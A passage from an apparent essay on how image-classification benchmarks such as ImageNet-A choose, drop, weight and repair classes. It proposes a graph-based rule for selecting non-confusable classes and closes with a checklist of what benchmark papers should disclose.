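Leaving categories out hides some of a model's reliance on context. But a model can still name an object because of its usual surroundings, as with snow and shovels. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same with hummingbird feeders and hummingbirds, dumpsters and garbage trucks, and wood and nails.

Without scenery categories, a benchmark can't show when a model would have labeled the scenery instead of the object. If "valley" is not an allowed answer, a model that would have chosen it for a photograph of a bison can get full credit for answering "bison". Usually that is the right outcome, because the photograph does show a valley. A tester who wants to study backgrounds can use a benchmark made for that purpose, such as Hard ImageNet, or use ImageNet-X, which Peychev and colleagues describe as a set of annotations recording how an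 ImageNet image differs from a typical example of its class, for instance in pose, background or lighting. With these annotations, the tester can compare accuracy on typical and unusual backgrounds without dropping any class.

### Choices that readers can't check

Designers who choose classes by hand could drop one because a favoured model does badly on it. Readers couldn't detect this from the description of ImageNet-A, which doesn't specify which rule removed which class. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Hendrycks and colleagues picked the classes before they collected the photographs, which limited their chances to tune the list to the results.

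A defender can add that every method relies on someone's judgement, and Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their superclasses reflect personal biases. But they printed every group and its members, so a reader who thinks an abacus doesn't belong with turnstiles can rerun the analysis without that group. Readers of the ImageNet-A paper can't check its choices this way because its list ends with "and so on".

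### A fixed list gets older

Hendrycks and colleagues dropped "iPod" because the product had changed, but the classes they kept can change too. The meaning of a class name can also change, as happened with "laptop" and "notebook".

With a fixed list of classes, a model from 2019 and one from 2026 can be compared on the same test. Any update puts that comparison at risk. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. Collecting more varied photographs would be easy, but old and new scores would no longer be comparable. Updating can also shrink a list. CrypticBio limited one of its tests to observations from September 2024 to April 2025 so that existing models would not have seen them, and this removed 26 of the test's 159 species.

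Vasudevan and colleagues recommend numbering each version of the labels and publishing every model's logits, so that anyone can score old models against new labels. This also works when a class is dropped, but somebody would have to run any new photographs through the old models.

### Reading a score on some classes as a score on all

A ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 92% of ordinary images from ImageNet-R's 200 classes, but only 76% of those from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Quoting the first figure as the model's ImageNet accuracy would overstate it by about 16 percentage points.

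The choice of classes can also change whether a model appears to beat people. Vasudevan and colleagues compared ViT-3B with the best of the people earlier researchers had tested on the same 1,000 images, and counted any acceptable label as correct.

| Classes | ViT-3B | Best person |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Organisms | 97.4% | 95.4% |
| Objects | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The model is ahead overall, but the person is ahead on objects. A benchmark that left out most animals would therefore support the opposite headline. (Some of these gaps come down to a few images, so neither headline is secure.)

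Anyone who quotes the score can easily meet this objection by also giving the number of classes. The designers can't make people do that, but they can put the number in the benchmark's name or the score's label.

### Keeping every class and weighting the errors

A benchmark could instead test all the classes and penalise serious errors more heavily. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 combinations of a true class and a wrong answer, too many to set each penalty by hand. A tester can work out severity from WordNet or group the classes by what matters to the user, as SnakeCLEF does by separating venomous snakes from harmless ones.

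The penalties depend on the use, even within one dataset. *FungiTastic* (2024) sets out two scenarios for the same fungi. In the first, calling a poisonous species edible carries a much larger penalty than the reverse. In the second, the larger penalty is for failing to detect that an image shows a species new to the system. A model that often answers "poisonous" might do well in the first scenario and badly in the second.

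A weighted score can also be hard to interpret. *Transfer Learning with Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Snake Identification* (2024) reports results from SnakeCLEF 2024, whose main score combines the four kinds of confusion with F1, an accuracy measure that weights rare and common species equally. The winner had an accuracy of 72.04% and a main score of 85.63. Another entry scored 0 for both accuracy and F1 but had a main score of 39.69, presumably because it avoided some of the worst confusions. A reader who saw only that main score might think the entry recognised a fair number of snakes. The contest's second measure adds up the penalties, which gave the winner 687 and the other entry 3,790. These totals show which entry did better, but they mean little without the number of test images and the size of each penalty.

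### Accepting any correct label

If a picture shows an ox and a barn, a tester can accept either answer, which handles backdrop classes and shared scenes without dropping any classes. Vasudevan and colleagues found that ViT-3B's accuracy, already 96.3% with several labels allowed per image, rose to 97.9% after their panel reviewed the remaining mistakes.

The difficulty is that reviewing has to continue as new models make new predictions. When the panel reviewed a second model, Greedy Soups, 198 of its apparent mistakes were predictions that nobody had checked before. The panel judged 82 of these correct and another 10 problematic. Without the review, the newer model would have been marked wrong for correct answers that older models had never given. Even for ImageNet-Major, where the panel tried to list every acceptable label for 68 images, four later models made five new predictions, one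 of which was correct.

Reviewers also disagree about which labels are correct. Kisel and colleagues collected the labels from several projects that had corrected ImageNet's validation set. They found that 57.2% of the images had been checked by more than one project, but only 33% of all the images had the same label in every project that checked them. If that 33% includes only images that several projects checked, those projects disagreed on about two in five of the images they had in common.

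This alternative has no effect on terriers. A picture of one Norwich terrier has one correct breed, however generous the tester is.

### Reporting minor and serious errors separately

A tester can also keep all the classes and publish two error rates, one for confusions within a superclass and one for everything else. For example, Peychev and colleagues' method left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 real mistakes unexplained, but only 29 of Greedy Soups' 249. The total fell by 34% and the unexplained mistakes by 53%. A single accuracy figure would not show that the newer model improved more on the errors that matter most to a robustness test.

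The method needs a map of similar classes, which someone has to draw by hand for each dataset with different classes. The map can also be wrong about individual errors. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel had classed 11 of Greedy Soups' 29 unexplained mistakes as confusions between similar classes.

This is probably the alternative most worth the effort for tests on ordinary ImageNet images, because the map already exists and a reader who disagrees with it can still add the two rates together. It doesn't help with wrong labels.

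### Repairing the classes

Some classes are a problem only because they are poorly defined. Kisel and colleagues suggest redefining "weasel" as one subgroup of the weasel family, the least weasel and its close relatives, which would require removing only a few images. "Laptop" and "notebook" could become one class with 2,600 training images. For ferrets, they suggest either a new class for the domestic animal or a single class for ferrets and polecats.

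The simplest repair is to rename the class. For example, every validation image in the "canoe" class shows a kayak, and renaming the class "kayak" raised OpenCLIP's accuracy on it from 48% to 100%. Renaming helps only models that match images to text, since other classifiers learned the class from its training images, most of which show canoes.

Other repairs take much more work. The black-footed ferret class needs new photographs, because so few of its images show the right species. The expert who relabelled the minks couldn't identify the animal with certainty in 30% of the pictures. Changing the classes also breaks comparisons with older results, and models trained on the old definitions may need retraining. Redefining the classes can't fix the terriers, because both breeds are already well defined.

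| Alternative | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Weight errors by severity | Penalties that suit a particular use | Wrong labels |
| Accept any correct label | A list of everything in each image, updated for new models | Confusion between lookalikes |
| Report minor and serious errors separately | A map of similar classes | Wrong labels |
| Repair the classes | Experts, new photographs, sometimes retraining | Lookalikes with good definitions |

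All four alternatives are more practical for an existing dataset than for a new collection of photographs, because someone has to label new photographs with every class in mind. Leaving classes out is still a sensible way to save that work, but designers could choose which ones to omit by a rule that readers can check.

### Choosing the classes by a stated rule

The classes can be pictured as points, with a line between any two that a person could confuse. The task is then to find the largest set of points with no line between any two of them, called an independent set, that still covers every broad category the benchmark needs.

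We can draw a line between two classes if they share one of Peychev and colleagues' superclasses. In this example, the list is chosen from ten ImageNet classes and must cover reptiles, dogs and objects.

| Class | Joined to |
|---|---|
| Agama | green lizard |
| Green lizard | agama, green mamba, green snake |
| Green mamba | green lizard, green snake |
| Green snake | green lizard, green mamba |
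| Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier |
| Norwich terrier | Norfolk terrier |
| Candle | jack-o'-lantern, torch |
| Jack-o'-lantern | candle |
| Torch | candle |
| Mask | none |

1. Take "mask", which has no lines.
2. Take one of the terriers. Nothing in the graph favours either, so the rule needs a tie-break. Alphabetical order gives "Norfolk terrier".
3. Take "jack-o'-lantern" and "torch". Taking "candle" would rule out both.
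4. Take "agama", which rules out "green lizard". One of the two snakes can then join the list, and alphabetical order gives "green mamba".

The result is six classes covering all three categories. Six is the maximum, because the list can take only one of the two terriers, one of "candle" and "torch", and one of the green lizard and the two green snakes. The only other candidates are the agama, the jack-o'-lantern and the mask. Starting with "green lizard" and "candle" would have given only four classes.

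Under this rule, a list drawn from all 1,000 classes can have at most 161 + 74 = 235 classes. It can include at most one class from each of the 161 superclasses, since two from the same superclass would be joined by a line. It can also include all 74 classes without a superclass, since they have no lines.

The list can't reach 235, because some superclasses overlap. One superclass covers green snakes and green lizards, but each of its five classes also belongs to either the superclass for all snakes or the one for lizards and salamanders. Thirteen superclasses are redundant in this way. Every class that has a superclass belongs to at least one of the other 148, so the maximum is 148 + 74 = 222.

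A list of 222 classes is possible. In 145 of those 148 superclasses, at least one class belongs to no other superclass, as "monarch" belongs only to the butterflies. One such class can be chosen from each of the 145 without any two sharing a superclass. "Green mamba", "flute" and "toaster" can represent the other three.

A list as long as ImageNet-A's could therefore follow the rule, but it would have fewer animals. Only 43 of the 148 superclasses contain animals, and three more animals have no superclass, so the list could include at most 46 animals. ImageNet-A has 75, so the list would have to leave out at least 29 of them.

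How well the rule works depends on which classes the lines join. One superclass contains both the pug and the Rottweiler, so the rule would never allow both, even though few people would confuse them. It would allow "bee", "honeycomb", "bee eater" and "apiary" (ImageNet's name for the bee house) together because they look nothing alike, even though they can appear in the same photograph. A designer could add lines for the 1,019 pairs of classes that Peychev and colleagues found together in ImageNet images. Coarse classes such as "mask" need a separate test, and so do rare classes, for which requiring a minimum number of available photographs would be enough.

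The designer still decides where to draw the lines and how to break ties. But anyone who uses the same map and tie-breaking rule will get the same list, and critics can object to where a particular line is drawn.

### What a benchmark paper should disclose

Whichever method the designers use, their paper should give enough detail for a reader to judge the class list and repeat the scoring:

1. The purpose of the selection: serious errors, reliable labels or both. The paper should also explain what counts as a serious error and whether that depends on the consequences.
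2. A definition of each rule, with a threshold where possible. "Often image backdrops" could become a maximum share of photographs in which the class is only the setting.
3. Every class left out, and the rule that removed it.
4. Who made the choice, when they made it, and whether they had already seen any model's results. If a second person applied the rules independently, the paper should report how often the two agreed.
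5. One final list with WordNet identifiers, rather than two that differ, as in the ImageNet-A supplement.
6. Which answers a model may give: only the classes on the list, or every class it was trained on.
7. Accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes, scored in the same way.
8. The confusable pairs that remain, and the share of several models' errors that fall between them. For ImageNet-A, this would have drawn attention to the three lizards.
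9. An estimate of how many labels are wrong, from annotators who haven't seen the original labels.
10. The dates of the photographs, a version number for the labels, and each model's logits for every class it was trained on, including those not on the list.
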